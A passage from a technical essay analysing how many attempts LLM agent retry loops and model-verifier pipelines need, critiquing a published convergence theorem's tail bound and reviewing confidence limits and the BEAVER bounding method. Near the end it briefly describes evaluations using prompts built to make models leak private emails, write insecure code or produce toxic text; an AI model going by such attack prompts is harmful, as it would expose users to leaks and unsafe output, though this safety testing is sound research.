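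The paper also gives a capped version of the algorithm. For any allowed failure probability δ, this version uses at most a constant times n^30 · (1 + log(1/δ)) questions on every run. For a given n, halving δ raises this limit by a fixed number of questions. The capped version returns a correct division with probability at least 1 − δ and otherwise reports failure. It checks every condition exactly before accepting a division, so it never returns an unfair one.

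This is a much stronger guarantee than termination with probability one, but a cap is useful only if the operator can run the process long enough to reach it. Nobody could run this protocol, because even with four people, a single attempt at one of its main procedures samples 2^528 (about 10^159) points of the cake.

### When the success probability changes

When an agent reads its earlier errors, its attempts aren't independent and its success probability isn't constant. The tail bound still holds if each attempt succeeds with probability at least p, whatever happened in the earlier attempts. The chance that the first k attempts all fail is then at most (1 − p)^k, because each further attempt multiplies it by at most 1 − p. If no sequence of errors pushes the success probability below 0.05, for example, the agent has at least a 99 percent chance of finishing within 90 attempts.

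This condition is too strict for an agent that works in stages, because an attempt at the first stage has no chance of finishing the whole task. Mackenzie and Suzuki's protocol has the same problem, since it must complete many procedures in turn, so they use a condition on the remaining work instead. Suppose that before every attempt, whatever has happened so far, the expected number of further attempts is at most H. Then for any block length B of at least 2H, the probability of needing more than rB attempts is at most 2^(−r).

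The proof uses Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative and has mean m, the probability that it reaches c is at most m/c.

1. At the start, the expected number of attempts is at most H. By Markov's inequality, the probability of needing more than B is at most H/B, which is at most one half.
2. Suppose the agent is still running after B attempts. The expected number of further attempts is still at most H, so the probability of needing more than another B is again at most one half.
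3. Each block therefore at least halves the probability that the agent is still running. After r blocks, it is at most 2^(−r).

The blocks need not be independent, because the condition covers every history. With H = 20 and B = 40, seven blocks (280 attempts) bring the failure probability below one percent. A loop with a constant p of 0.05 also has H = 20, but its failure probability falls below one percent after only 90 attempts.

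Much of this gap comes from the proof, which uses the condition only once every 40 attempts. We can do better by using it after every attempt. Let S(t) be the probability that the agent is still running after t attempts, and let A(t) = S(t) + S(t + 1) + …, which is the expected number of attempts after the first t. The condition says that A(t) ≤ H · S(t). Hence

A(t + 1) = A(t) − S(t) ≤ (1 − 1/H) · A(t),

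and since A(0) is at most H, A(t) is at most H(1 − 1/H)^t. For a whole number H, the first H terms of A(t) are all at least S(t + H − 1), so

S(t + H − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/H)^t.

For H = 20 and t = 90, this gives a failure probability below one percent after 109 attempts. The same condition does not guarantee this after 108. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.05 at each of its first 89 attempts, and otherwise needs exactly 20 more, meets the condition but has a 1.04 percent chance of still running after 108 attempts.

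An average measured from the start of each run can't serve as H. In the previous section's example where p has density 2p, the mean is two attempts, but after n failures the loop needs n + 2 more attempts on average. With H = 2 and B = 4, the block bound would give a probability below one in a million for more than 80 attempts, when the true probability is about one in 3,300.

### Tail bounds from the program itself

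For a program with known probabilities, researchers can derive tail bounds from its code. They look for a ranking supermartingale, which assigns each state a nonnegative number that falls by at least one on average with every step until the program stops. The starting number is an upper limit on the expected running time. For a retry loop with p = 0.05, we can assign 20 to "still running" and 0 to "accepted". After one attempt the average is 0.95 × 20 = 19, one less than before, so the expected number of attempts is at most 20.

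When the mean number of attempts is 20, Markov's inequality guarantees a 99 percent chance of success only within 1,999 attempts. *Tail Probabilities for Randomized Program Runtimes via Martingales for Higher Moments* (Kura, Urabe and Hasuo, 2018) improves on this by also bounding the higher moments of the running time T, which are the averages of T², T³ and so on. Bounding the second moment requires a bound on the first, because one more step turns T² into (T + 1)² = T² + 2T + 1. The method therefore searches for several bounding functions at once.

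For the retry loop, the second moment M satisfies M = 1 + 0.95 · (2 × 20 + M), which gives M = 780. Applying Markov's inequality to T² bounds the probability of T reaching d by 780/d², which guarantees at least a 99 percent chance of success within 279 attempts. The third moment, 45,620, lowers this to 165 attempts. The exact number is 90, so each further moment brings the bound closer.

Kura and colleagues automate the search by writing the unknown functions as linear or polynomial formulas and using optimisation to find the coefficients. In their example program, x and y both start at 2. In each round, the program draws a random number between −2 and 1, and an adversary decides whether to add it to x or to y. The program stops when x or y is no longer positive. The method proves that the program runs for 400 steps or more with probability at most 0.0684, whatever the adversary does.

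The true probability is much smaller. The adversary can't influence x + y, which changes by the random number in either case and falls by 0.5 per round on average. If a round takes four steps, the program completes about 99 rounds in 400 steps. It is still running then only if the 99 random numbers add up to more than −4, although their mean sum is −49.5. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random numbers strays from its mean, gives a loose upper bound of about one percent on this probability. The automatic method is less precise, but nobody has to notice that x + y is the right quantity to follow.

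A developer could apply either calculation to an agent by treating each model call as a random draw. But like the algorithms in the previous section, both calculations need probabilities, or at least limits on them, that the agent's code doesn't contain.

### A cap for each step of a long task

An agent that works through a chain of steps can keep each accepted result and retry only the current step. Liu and colleagues calculate how large a cap each step needs. Their agent makes up to R attempts at a step, keeps the first result that passes the check, and abandons the whole task if all R fail. The calculation uses two limits that must hold whenever all earlier results are correct:

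- The check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ.
- An accepted result is wrong with probability at most α. This is the share of errors among accepted results, which the third section wrote as b/(a + b), and not the rate f at which the checker accepts wrong outputs.

At least one of the R attempts passes with probability at least 1 − ρ^R, and the first to pass is correct with probability at least 1 − α. The whole chain of n steps is therefore correct with probability at least

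[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^n.

Consider a task with 20 steps, a rejection probability of 0.5, and an allowed failure probability of 0.01. If one accepted result in 10,000 is wrong, the formula gives 98.8 percent with eleven attempts per step and 99.3 percent with twelve, so the cap should be twelve. But if one accepted result in 1,000 is wrong, no cap is large enough, because even with unlimited retries the guarantee can't exceed 0.999^20, or about 98.0 percent.

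A finite cap can guarantee a failure probability of at most δ only if α is below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n), which is roughly δ/n for small δ. In the example, this limit on α is about 0.0005. A chain of 200 steps needs an error rate ten times lower. If the checker improves by that factor, the cap rises only from 12 to 15. For long tasks, the required accuracy of accepted results is therefore much harder to achieve than the required number of retries.

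Liu and colleagues point out that this limit assumes the worst case, in which the agent never recovers from an accepted error. An agent that can notice and repair earlier mistakes may succeed with a less accurate check.

With a cap of twelve attempts per step, the 20 steps use at most 240 attempts. If each attempt is rejected with probability 0.5, the expected total is below 40. Solving the whole chain afresh each time would take far more computation. If each step is right half the time, about one complete run in a million is right, and a 99 percent chance of getting at least one correct run takes about 4.8 million runs.

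The figure of 40 assumes that later steps are no harder after an accepted error, which may not be true. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound that lets rejection probabilities after an error take any value. For n steps with a cap of R attempts each, the expected total is at most n + 3nR/ln(n + 1). A state where the check rejects almost everything can use up many attempts, but it is also likely to exhaust the cap and end the run. For 20 steps and a cap of twelve, the bound is about 256, which is more than the 240 attempts the caps allow. With the same cap, the bound falls to half of what the caps allow only for chains of more than 1,300 steps.

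Both results assume that each retry starts from the same saved state and doesn't use feedback from the rejected attempts. The paper's experiments examine whether models benefit from keeping an earlier result, but don't test the guarantees. The researchers paired 500 mathematics problems and asked models to solve the second problem of each pair with or without material from the first. Across four DeepSeek models, average success on the second problem was 36.2 percent without that material, 57.2 percent with the first answer, and 58.3 percent with the first answer and its reasoning.

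This is weaker support for keeping results than it looks, because the second problem didn't depend on the first, so the first answer shouldn't have helped. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may explain the improvement, and the scores don't require the first answer to be right. A proper test would need a long chain in which each step uses the one before.

### Giving up on a problem to save the budget

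So far, the cap has depended on how reliably the agent must finish one task. When many problems share a budget, each extra attempt at a hard problem leaves one fewer for the others. *More Bang for the Buck* compares two ways of using such a budget. An agent that solves to completion keeps trying each problem until it succeeds. Under Reset and Discard, which the paper proposes, the agent tries each problem once, removes the solved ones, and starts another round with the rest.

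The second method does better because, as the previous section showed, a problem is likely to be hard if an attempt at it has already failed. The paper proves that moving on after every attempt maximises the expected number of solved problems for any distribution of difficulty, if attempts are independent and nobody knows the difficulties in advance.

Suppose an agent has 100 problems whose chances p of being solved on each attempt are uniformly distributed between zero and one, and it tries every unsolved problem once per round. After n rounds, it has solved 100 · n/(n + 1) problems on average and made 100 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) attempts. Ten rounds solve about 91 problems in about 293 attempts. If the agent instead works on each problem until it is solved, the same number of attempts solves only about 50, because a few hard problems use up most of them. Working in rounds has no advantage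 if the agent must solve all 100, since each problem then needs the same number of attempts regardless of order.

On GSM8K, a small Llama model solved 81 percent of the problems in the first round. Retrying each problem until it was solved reached only 34 percent with the same number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, a coding agent needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same number of issues. The models are old, but the comparison depends more on how much the problems vary in difficulty than on the average success rate.

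The method also works with an imperfect checker, as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Repeated independent checks improve an answer under the same condition. The proof doesn't cover agents that learn from their failures, although Reset and Discard did better in a preliminary comparison with a method that showed the model its previous wrong answer.

Reset and Discard maximises the number of solved problems, so it offers no guarantee for any particular one. If new problems keep arriving, the agent never retries a problem, and a customer whose problem has p = 0.05 gets an answer 5 percent of the time. Raising that customer's chance to 99 percent may take 90 attempts, which could instead solve about 45 new problems if their average success rate is one half.

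## What does a published convergence theorem for model-and-verifier loops guarantee?

In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Sun and colleagues (2025) claim termination with probability one, a finite expected number of attempts and a tail bound for an agent in which a language model writes code and a formal verifier checks it. A formal verifier tries to prove that a program meets a precise specification. If the program doesn't, the verifier can often return a counterexample, which is a run of the program that violates the specification. Dantas and colleagues have in mind ESBMC, a verifier for C and C++ programs.

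The theorem's model is a pipeline of four stages of work and a final state called Verified. The stages begin with code generation and compilation and end with the verifier's search for a proof. At each attempt, the agent passes its current stage with probability δ. Otherwise it stays there and tries again. The attempts are independent, and δ is the same at every stage and attempt.

Let T be the total number of attempts over all four stages. In the paper's second version, the theorem makes three claims for any δ above zero:

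- The agent reaches Verified with probability one.
- The mean of T is 4/δ.
- P(T > k) ≤ α(1 − δ)^k for every k, where α is a constant that doesn't depend on k.

The first claim holds because the agent can reach the end from any stage with positive probability. The second holds because each of the four stages is a retry loop that takes 1/δ attempts on average, which gives a mean total of 4/δ. With δ = 0.3, that is about 13.3 attempts.

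Dantas and colleagues usefully go beyond the first claim by giving a mean and a tail bound. An operator can plan with these, and an experiment could show that either is wrong. But Dantas and colleagues also describe the result as "a hard limit on computational costs". A mean is not a hard limit, since about 42 percent of runs take longer than the mean when δ = 0.3.

The mean also depends on the assumption that the agent never loses progress. In a real pipeline, a failed proof may send the agent back to rewrite the code, which then has to compile again. If every failure sends the agent back to the first stage, it needs four successes in a row, which take (δ^(−4) − 1)/(1 − δ) attempts on average. For δ = 0.5 this is 30 attempts instead of 8, and for δ = 0.3 it is about 175 instead of 13.3. This version also terminates with probability one, so an operator can't use the first claim to work out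 which of the two means to expect.

### The tail bound is too small

The third claim is false as stated. When δ = 0.9, for example, the agent is certain to be still running after three attempts, because four stages need at least four. Dantas and colleagues define α as the norm (a measure of size) of a matrix derived from the chain. If we read this as the matrix's largest row sum, α is 4/δ, or about 4.4. The bound then implies that the chance of the agent still running after three attempts is at most 0.4 percent. Two other common norms give an even smaller α.

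Dantas and colleagues don't compare their bound with the exact probability, but the calculation is short. The agent is still running after k attempts exactly when at most three of them have succeeded. Hence

P(T > k) = (1 − δ)^k · [1 + k·r + C(k, 2)·r² + C(k, 3)·r³], with r = δ/(1 − δ),

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k attempts succeed. For δ = 0.3 and k = 40, this is about 6.0 × 10^(−4). The stated bound is about 8.5 × 10^(−6), which is some 70 times too small.

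A larger constant wouldn't solve the problem, because the last term in the brackets grows like k³ and the bracketed sum eventually exceeds any fixed α. With δ = 0.3, the sum is about 939 at k = 40 and about 13,700 at k = 100, while α is 13.3. With a single stage, the sum is just 1, leaving the exact tail of an ordinary retry loop.

The error comes from the matrix Q, which lists the probabilities of moving between the four unfinished stages. Its diagonal entries are all 1 − δ, the probability of staying in the same stage. The proof treats Q as if these were its only nonzero entries, but the entries just above the diagonal are all δ, the probability of moving to the next stage. Without them, the agent could never get from the first stage to the second. They also produce the extra terms in the brackets, because a run still going after k attempts may have passed up to three stages at many different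 times.

An operator who used the stated bound to set a timeout would stop too many runs. For δ = 0.3:

| Allowed failure probability | Timeout from the stated bound | Actual failure probability | Timeout needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 attempts | 8.6% | 30 attempts |
| 0.1% | 27 attempts | 2.0% | 39 attempts |
| 0.01% | 34 attempts | 0.32% | 47 attempts |
| 0.001% | 40 attempts | 0.060% | 54 attempts |

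The agent's timeout rate exceeds the target by a larger factor when the target is stricter. It is about nine times a target of one percent and about 60 times a target of 0.001 percent. This matters because Dantas and colleagues recommend the bound for setting timeouts in safety-critical systems.

The paper's own simulation contradicts the bound. With δ = 0.3, the reported 99th percentile is 30 attempts, so about one percent of the runs lasted at least that long. The bound allows at most 0.04 percent. The paper also plots the share of unfinished runs on a logarithmic scale and cites the nearly straight lines as confirmation of an exponential tail. But a factor of k³ would bend those lines only slightly, so the plot can't confirm the constant.

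The weaker claim that the tail falls exponentially is correct, and a slightly slower decay rate repairs the bound. For δ = 0.3, the average of 1.25^M over the number of attempts M at one stage is 0.3 × 1.25/(1 − 0.7 × 1.25) = 3, so the average of 1.25^T over all four stages is 3^4 = 81. Markov's inequality then gives P(T > k) ≤ 81 × 0.8^(k+1). This bound is valid but loose, at about 0.9 percent for k = 40. The exact formula is better in practice because it has only four terms, and it follows from the paper's remark that T has a negative binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of attempts needed for a fixed number of successes.

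### The simulations contain no language model

The abstract describes "an extensive empirical campaign comprising more than 90,000 trials". In each trial, a program added up four random numbers drawn from a geometric distribution, without using a language model to write code or ESBMC to check it. The program ran 10,000 trials for each of nine values of δ, from 0.1 to 0.9, and all 90,000 together took about a tenth of a second.

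The trials test the arithmetic. For δ = 0.9, the simulated mean was 4.443 attempts, close to the predicted 4.444. This result also counts against the paper's second formula for the mean, 4/δ − 3, which would give 1.4 attempts. That formula can't be right, since an agent that never fails still needs four attempts.

But the simulation can't test whether δ is constant or whether attempts are independent, because the program that generated the numbers used a constant δ and independent attempts. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fit "mathematically validates" their assumption of four independent stages. On the forum Hacker News, the commenter brantmv made the same objection to *Designing Predictable LLM-Verifier Systems for Formal Method Guarantee*, describing the experiment as a test of basic Markov chain theory and not of the model.

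The reported 100 percent success rate is also less informative than it sounds. A trial counted as a success if it finished within 1,000 attempts. Even at the lowest value, δ = 0.1, the chance of taking longer is about 4 × 10^(−41), so a 100 percent success rate was almost certain. With δ = 0.001, the theorem would still guarantee verification with probability one, but only about 2 percent of trials would finish within 1,000 attempts. The paper's statement that the results support deployment "regardless of capability δ" therefore doesn't follow.

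Dantas and colleagues also divide the values of δ into three regions: marginal (below 0.3), practical (0.3 to 0.6) and high-performance (above 0.6). They report a "phase transition" near 0.3, where run lengths become much more predictable. But the standard deviation of T, 2√(1 − δ)/δ, falls smoothly, with no abrupt change at 0.3. It is about 19.0 at δ = 0.1, 8.9 at 0.2, 5.6 at 0.3 and 3.9 at 0.4. An operator therefore has no reason to treat 0.29 and 0.31 differently, though the regions may be convenient labels.

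Testing a new model on synthetic data is a reasonable first step. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), which studies series of checks that tend to make the same mistakes, also uses only synthetic data. But it describes this as a test of whether its method recovers known values, and lists measurements on real models and verifiers as work in progress.

Another Hacker News commenter, in the discussion under PaulHoule's post, objected that almost-sure convergence is no help to someone who can wait only an hour, a year or even a century. That is a fair criticism of the claim that the loop converges for every δ above zero, but the commenter overlooks the formula 4/δ, which does tell an operator something about time if they know that δ is, say, 0.3. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on whether anyone can supply δ.

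### Where the values of δ come from

The paper lists seven published results to show that δ can be measured:

| System | Task | δ |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34b-Instruct | Finding loop invariants | 0.360 |
| Baldur | Writing whole proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL | 0.479 |
| GPT-4 | Repairing security vulnerabilities | 0.543 |
| Baldur with Thor | Writing whole proofs for Isabelle/HOL | 0.657 |
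| Various models | Finding loop invariants | 0.780 |
| AutoSpec | Writing specifications | 0.790 |
| AssertLLM | Writing assertions for hardware | 0.880 |

(A loop invariant is a statement that remains true on every pass through a program's loop. Verifiers often need one to prove anything about the loop.)

These are success rates over collections of problems, whereas the convergence theorem requires the probability of success on the particular problem. Dantas and colleagues themselves describe the result for Baldur with Thor, two proof-writing systems, as 65.7 percent of theorems proved automatically. If δ were 0.657 for every theorem at every stage, only about four runs in a million would be unfinished after 20 attempts. But if the systems can prove 65.7 percent of the theorems and have almost no chance on the others, about a third of the runs would still be unfinished. We can't distinguish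 these cases from one attempt per problem, for the reason given in the section on expected cost.

The figures also don't measure the probability of passing one stage out of four, so 0.657 can't be put directly into 4/δ, which would give a mean of 6.1 attempts. The paper's introduction defines δ as the success rate of a single attempt at a verification task. If that means the whole task, the mean number of attempts is 1/δ, or about 1.5, with no factor of four. If 0.657 is instead the probability of passing all four stages without a failure, the probability of passing each stage is about 0.90, and the mean is about 4.4 attempts.

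Some of the table's entries may not be for single attempts. The CodeLlama entry mentions 15 candidates. If 0.36 is the share of problems solved by at least one of 15 independent candidates, and all the problems were equally hard, a single candidate would succeed only about 3 percent of the time. AutoSpec's figure is for a system that combines a language model with static analysis (examining a program without running it) and a validation step.

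Different stages will probably also have different success rates. The mean number of attempts is then the sum of the means for the four stages, so the hardest stage can account for most of it. If three stages have a success probability of 0.9 and the last has 0.1, the average probability is 0.7 and the formula gives 4/0.7, or about 5.7 attempts. The correct mean is about 13.3, and the last stage accounts for ten of those attempts. Dantas and colleagues plan to measure separate rates for different stages in future work.

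### How real verification loops behave

*ConVer* (2026) presents a tool that combines language models with ESBMC and retries when a counterexample shows that an attempt was inadequate. On a benchmark of 45 C programs, the tool verified 82 to 96 percent, depending on the language model. Over 93 percent of the verified programs needed only one iteration.

This is hard to reconcile with a constant success probability. Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest-scoring model, verified 37 programs, or 82 percent. If the 93 percent figure holds for this model too, about 35 of them passed at the first iteration, and later iterations verified only about two of the remaining ten. With a constant success probability of 35/45, the second iteration alone should have verified about eight of the ten. The sample is small, and the runs on some of the ten may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the model. Still, the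 pattern looks more like a mixture of easy and very hard programs than like a set of programs that all have the same chance of passing at each iteration.

Real loops can also end without an answer. In the experiments of *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026), language models wrote partial specifications and the verifier ESBMC checked them, with at most five rounds of refinement per target. A query could run out of time or memory, ESBMC could crash, or the call to the language model could fail. The paper reports success rates both with and without counting these cases as failures.

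The four-stage chain has no state for such an outcome. Suppose δ is 0.3 and each attempt also has a one percent chance of ending the run for good. The agent passes a stage before such a failure with probability 0.3/0.31, so the probability that it completes all four stages and reaches verification falls from one to (0.3/0.31)^4, or about 88 percent.

The models in these experiments also ran at temperature 0, which normally gives the same output for the same prompt, so a retry helps only if the prompt has changed. Such a loop relies on the attempts being dependent, but the theorem assumes they are independent.

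The meaning of the Verified state also depends on how the operator runs the verifier. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool, distinguishes two methods. Bounded model checking searches for violations only up to a fixed depth, so it can miss a bug that appears after more steps. K-induction also proves that if the property has held for k consecutive steps, it holds at the next one, so a successful proof covers runs of every length. The theorem is about the number of attempts needed to reach Verified and is the same for both methods.

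Neither method checks that the specification expresses what the user wanted. If the specification is wrong, or the language model wrote one that is too weak, the agent can reach Verified with a useless program. There may also be no program that satisfies the specification, and Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can solve every verification problem. As with any retry loop, an operator therefore has to establish that even δ > 0 holds for the task at hand.

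### Can an agent recalibrate δ as it runs?

Dantas and colleagues justify their chain partly by arguing that each step of a language model's written reasoning depends only on the step before. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which uses a similar chain to study long reasoning, calls this "a modelling assumption rather than an exact description", since a transformer reads its whole context. Treating the entire context as the state would make the assumption true, but the chain would then have far more than five states, and each could have its own success probability.

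The paper's limitations section covers much of this. It describes a constant δ as a simplification and lists the possibility that performance may drift as the context fills up. It also says that five states may miss partial progress within a stage, that each kind of task needs its own measurement of δ, and that very small values of δ need further analysis. Validation with real language models is left to future work. The conclusion is much less cautious and describes the work as turning trial and error into "a verifiable engineering discipline".

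To deal with drift, Dantas and colleagues propose estimating δ while the agent runs. A monitor would calculate the success rate over a sliding window of recent attempts. If the rate fell below 0.3, the agent would clear its context or raise the sampling temperature.

Clearing the context may well help an agent that has filled it with failed attempts, but not if the problem itself is hard, because the success rate will stay low after every reset. The proposal also treats δ as constant between changes, which isn't enough for the theorem, because the agent may never finish if successive values can fall towards zero.

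As with a single retry loop, a lower limit on the success probability would be enough. If the next attempt succeeds with probability at least d at every stage, whatever happened before, the mean number of attempts is at most 4/d, and the exact four-term formula with δ = d gives an upper bound on the probability that the loop is still running after k attempts.

A sliding window is a poor way to find d, because a single run contains too few attempts. With δ = 0.5, a run lasts eight attempts on average. A window of ten would show a success rate below 0.3 about 5 percent of the time even if δ had not changed. If δ had dropped to 0.2, the window would miss the drop about a third of the time. A longer window would be more reliable, but a finished run contains exactly four successes, however long it took. The monitor would therefore have to combine attempts from many tasks, and its estimate would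 again be an average over easy and hard problems.

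## How can a lower bound on the success probability be obtained?

A deadline guarantee requires a number that the termination proof doesn't supply. To promise success within 90 attempts with probability 0.99, an operator must know either that every attempt succeeds with probability at least about 0.05, or that the loop succeeds within 90 attempts at least 99 percent of the time. The operator needs a lower bound rather than an estimate, because the true value may be lower than the estimate. The bound must also be much larger than the 10^(−3606) that softmax provides.

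The operator can run the agent many times and count the successes. If the model's token probabilities are available, the operator can also add up the probabilities of acceptable answers without sampling.

### Counting successes

Suppose an agent makes n independent attempts at one task and x of them succeed. The obvious estimate of the success probability p is x/n. A method that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934 also gives a lower limit. The 95 percent lower limit is the value of p at which the probability of x or more successes is exactly 5 percent. For any smaller p, that probability is below 5 percent.

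For one success in 100 attempts, the limit solves

1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.05,

which gives p = 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.00051. The estimate of 0.01 suggests that 459 attempts are enough for a 99 percent chance of success. The lower limit supports only a figure of 8,979.

With no successes, the lower limit is zero, because "zero or more successes" is certain whatever p is. A lower limit of zero gives no finite deadline. After 100 failures, the upper limit solves (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 and is about 3 percent. The operator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that a 99 percent chance of success takes at least 154 attempts, but can't name any number that would be enough.

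| Successes | Estimate of p | 95% lower limit | Attempts for 99%, from the estimate | Attempts for 99%, from the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| 1 of 100 | 0.01 | 0.00051 | 459 | 8,979 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0054 | 459 | about 850 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 90 |
| 100 of 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 2 |

The estimate is most misleading when successes are rare. A test of 100 attempts is enough to set a fairly tight deadline if half of them succeed, but a 1 percent success rate requires a much larger test. A single attempt that succeeds supports a deadline of 90 attempts, which is shorter than the deadline supported by one success in 100 attempts.

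The confidence level is a second source of error. In repeated tests, the lower limit would exceed the true p up to 5 percent of the time, and the loop may then miss its deadline more often than one time in a hundred. Over the test and the later run together, the probability that the operator sets a deadline and the loop misses it is therefore at most 5 + 1 = 6 percent. To reduce this to 1 percent, the operator could allow half a percent for each source of error. One success in 100 attempts would then support a deadline of about 106,000 attempts.

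These limits also assume that every attempt is at the same task. Attempts at different tasks give a limit only for the average success probability, which can be high even when some tasks are very hard (see the section on expected cost).

### Testing the whole loop

An operator who cares about a population of tasks can treat each complete run as one trial. Suppose the operator draws 299 tasks at random from those the agent will face, allows up to 90 attempts on each, and sees all 299 succeed. The lower 95 percent confidence limit on the probability of success within 90 attempts is then 0.05^(1/299), which is just over 99 percent.

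This test remains valid if p varies or the attempts within a run depend on one another. The agent can read its earlier errors, fill up its context and face a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because the operator records only whether each run succeeded within the cap. The runs must be independent of one another, and later tasks must come from the same population as the tested ones. The operator should fix the cap before looking at the results, since trying several caps and choosing the one with the best result would invalidate the confidence level.

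If one run fails, the operator needs 473 runs instead of 299 to support the same 99 percent guarantee. A 99.9 percent guarantee takes 2,995 runs without a failure. If the guarantee is about correct answers, somebody also has to judge correctness by a better standard than the loop's own checker. The guarantee is an average over tasks, so it offers little assurance to a user whose task is among the hardest 1 percent.

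### Adding up the probabilities of acceptable answers

Sampling ignores information that a language model provides for free, namely the exact probability of each output. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, which they revised in 2026, present a program that uses these probabilities to bound p from both sides. It needs a fixed prompt and a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same response. It then works as follows:

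1. Start with the empty text, which has probability one and is unresolved.
2. Choose the most probable unresolved text.
3. If the text is unfinished, run the model on it once to get the probability of every possible next token. Replace the text with its continuations, whose probabilities add up to that of the original.
4. If the text is a finished response, run the checker on it and add its probability to the accepted or the rejected total.
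5. Repeat from step 2 until every unresolved text has a probability no higher than a chosen tolerance, or until the budget runs out.

At every stage, the probabilities of the accepted, rejected and unresolved texts sum to one. The total probability of the accepted texts is therefore a lower bound on the success probability p, and one minus the total for the rejected texts is an upper bound. Both bounds are certain to hold no matter when the program stops, so neither needs a confidence level.

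Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy model that is asked to list all files in a directory, including hidden ones. The checker rejects any response that contains the commands "rm" or "chmod" or the path "/etc/passwd". The first run of the model gives "ls" a probability of 0.60, "echo" 0.15 and "rm" 0.12, with the remaining 0.13 spread over three other options. BEAVER extends "ls" and then "ls -la", and finds that the complete response is "ls -la" with probability 0.30 and "ls" with probability 0.18. The checker accepts both, so p is at least 0.48 after three runs of the model.

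If p is at least 0.48, the probability that a loop resending the prompt fails on all eleven of its first independent attempts is at most 0.52^11, or about 0.00075, so it succeeds within eleven attempts with probability at least 99.9 percent. If BEAVER continues to a tolerance of 0.08, it takes five more runs of the model and finishes with bounds of 0.58 and 0.91. The new lower bound guarantees at least a 99.9 percent chance of success within eight attempts, and the upper bound shows that two attempts are too few to reach 99.9 percent.

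However, this checker tests only whether a command is harmless. Plain "ls" doesn't show hidden files, so a loop that stops on it hasn't done what the user asked. With a stricter checker that accepts "ls -la" and rejects "ls", the lower bound at the same point would be 0.30, and the guarantee would require 20 attempts.

Extending the most probable unfinished text first also requires the fewest extensions. To reach a tolerance of ε, any method of this kind must extend every unfinished text with probability above ε, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER extends exactly these. Fewer than 1/ε texts of any given length can have a probability above ε, so with a length limit of L tokens, BEAVER extends fewer than L/ε texts.

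That count is why the method works poorly on long outputs. In the earlier example, a model gives a 200-token program a probability of about 4 × 10^(−20), even though nine in ten of its attempts pass the tests. If no other program is more probable, BEAVER would have to find more than 10^19 accepted programs before its lower bound reached 0.48. A tester who ran the agent 100 times and saw 90 successes would have a 95 percent lower confidence limit of about 0.84.

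### How tight are the bounds in practice?

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They limited responses to 16 tokens in a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, and to 32 in tests of insecure code and toxic language. Each test used 300 prompts, which combined a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. They counted a prompt as safe if BEAVER proved that at least 90 percent of the probability belonged to acceptable responses, and as risky if it proved that less than 90 percent did.

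The comparison method draws complete responses and adds the exact probability of each new one to the accepted or rejected total. Its bounds are also valid, but computation is wasted whenever a response is drawn again. On toxicity, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as this method, with less than a quarter of the computation. On insecure code, it identified 1.2 times as many.

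The large gain on toxicity comes from the upper bounds. A deadline depends on the lower bound, which hardly improved:

| Model (toxicity test) | Mean lower bound, sampling | Mean lower bound, BEAVER | Mean upper bound, sampling | Mean upper bound, BEAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.654 | 0.684 | 0.997 | 0.908 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.552 | 0.566 | 0.996 | 0.786 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.954 | 0.317 |
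| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.972 | 0.237 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.977 | 0.394 |

Acceptable responses may be more varied than unacceptable ones. Wadhwa and colleagues found an example of this in tests of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In 301 cases, the reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking included a decision to refuse a toxic request, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe in only one. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and each wording was too improbable for BEAVER to reach.

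The results for insecure code are more useful for deadlines. Across all five models, BEAVER proved 214 of 1,500 prompts safe, compared with 126 for sampling. For each of the 214 prompts, p is at least 0.9, so a loop with the same checker would succeed within three attempts with probability at least 99.9 percent.

An operator can combine such proofs with the Clopper–Pearson method to cover prompts that nobody has tested. For Qwen3-4B, 54 of the 300 randomly drawn prompts on insecure code were safe. The 95 percent interval for the safe share is 13.8 to 22.8 percent, so at that confidence level, at least 13.8 percent of the prompts in that population have p ≥ 0.9. Wadhwa and colleagues use this calculation for risky prompts, but it works equally well for safe ones.

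Tighter bounds require much more computation. On insecure code with Qwen3-4B, cutting the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrowed the average gap between the bounds from 0.39 to 0.15 but raised the average number of model runs per prompt from about 220 to 6,100. In the main experiments, with a tolerance of 0.001, a prompt took about two minutes.

A lower bound on p is enough for a deadline, so an operator could also use a one-sided method. Nazeri and colleagues (2026) search for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. Searching for accepted responses instead would give a lower bound on p. Wadhwa and colleagues compared the search for harmful responses with BEAVER, using equal budgets per prompt. The search identified fewer risky prompts, for instance 12 of 50 on insecure code, while BEAVER identified 19. They didn't test a search for accepted responses.

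BEAVER needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which companies usually don't reveal when they offer a model only through an online service. The published bounds cover sampling at temperature 1 with a checker that examines only the response, so they don't apply to a coding agent that edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results. The computed probabilities also vary slightly between runs, and the bounds are exact only for the probabilities used to calculate them. Wadhwa and colleagues give this variation as one reason why some of their counts differ by up to two prompts.

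### Bounded model checking

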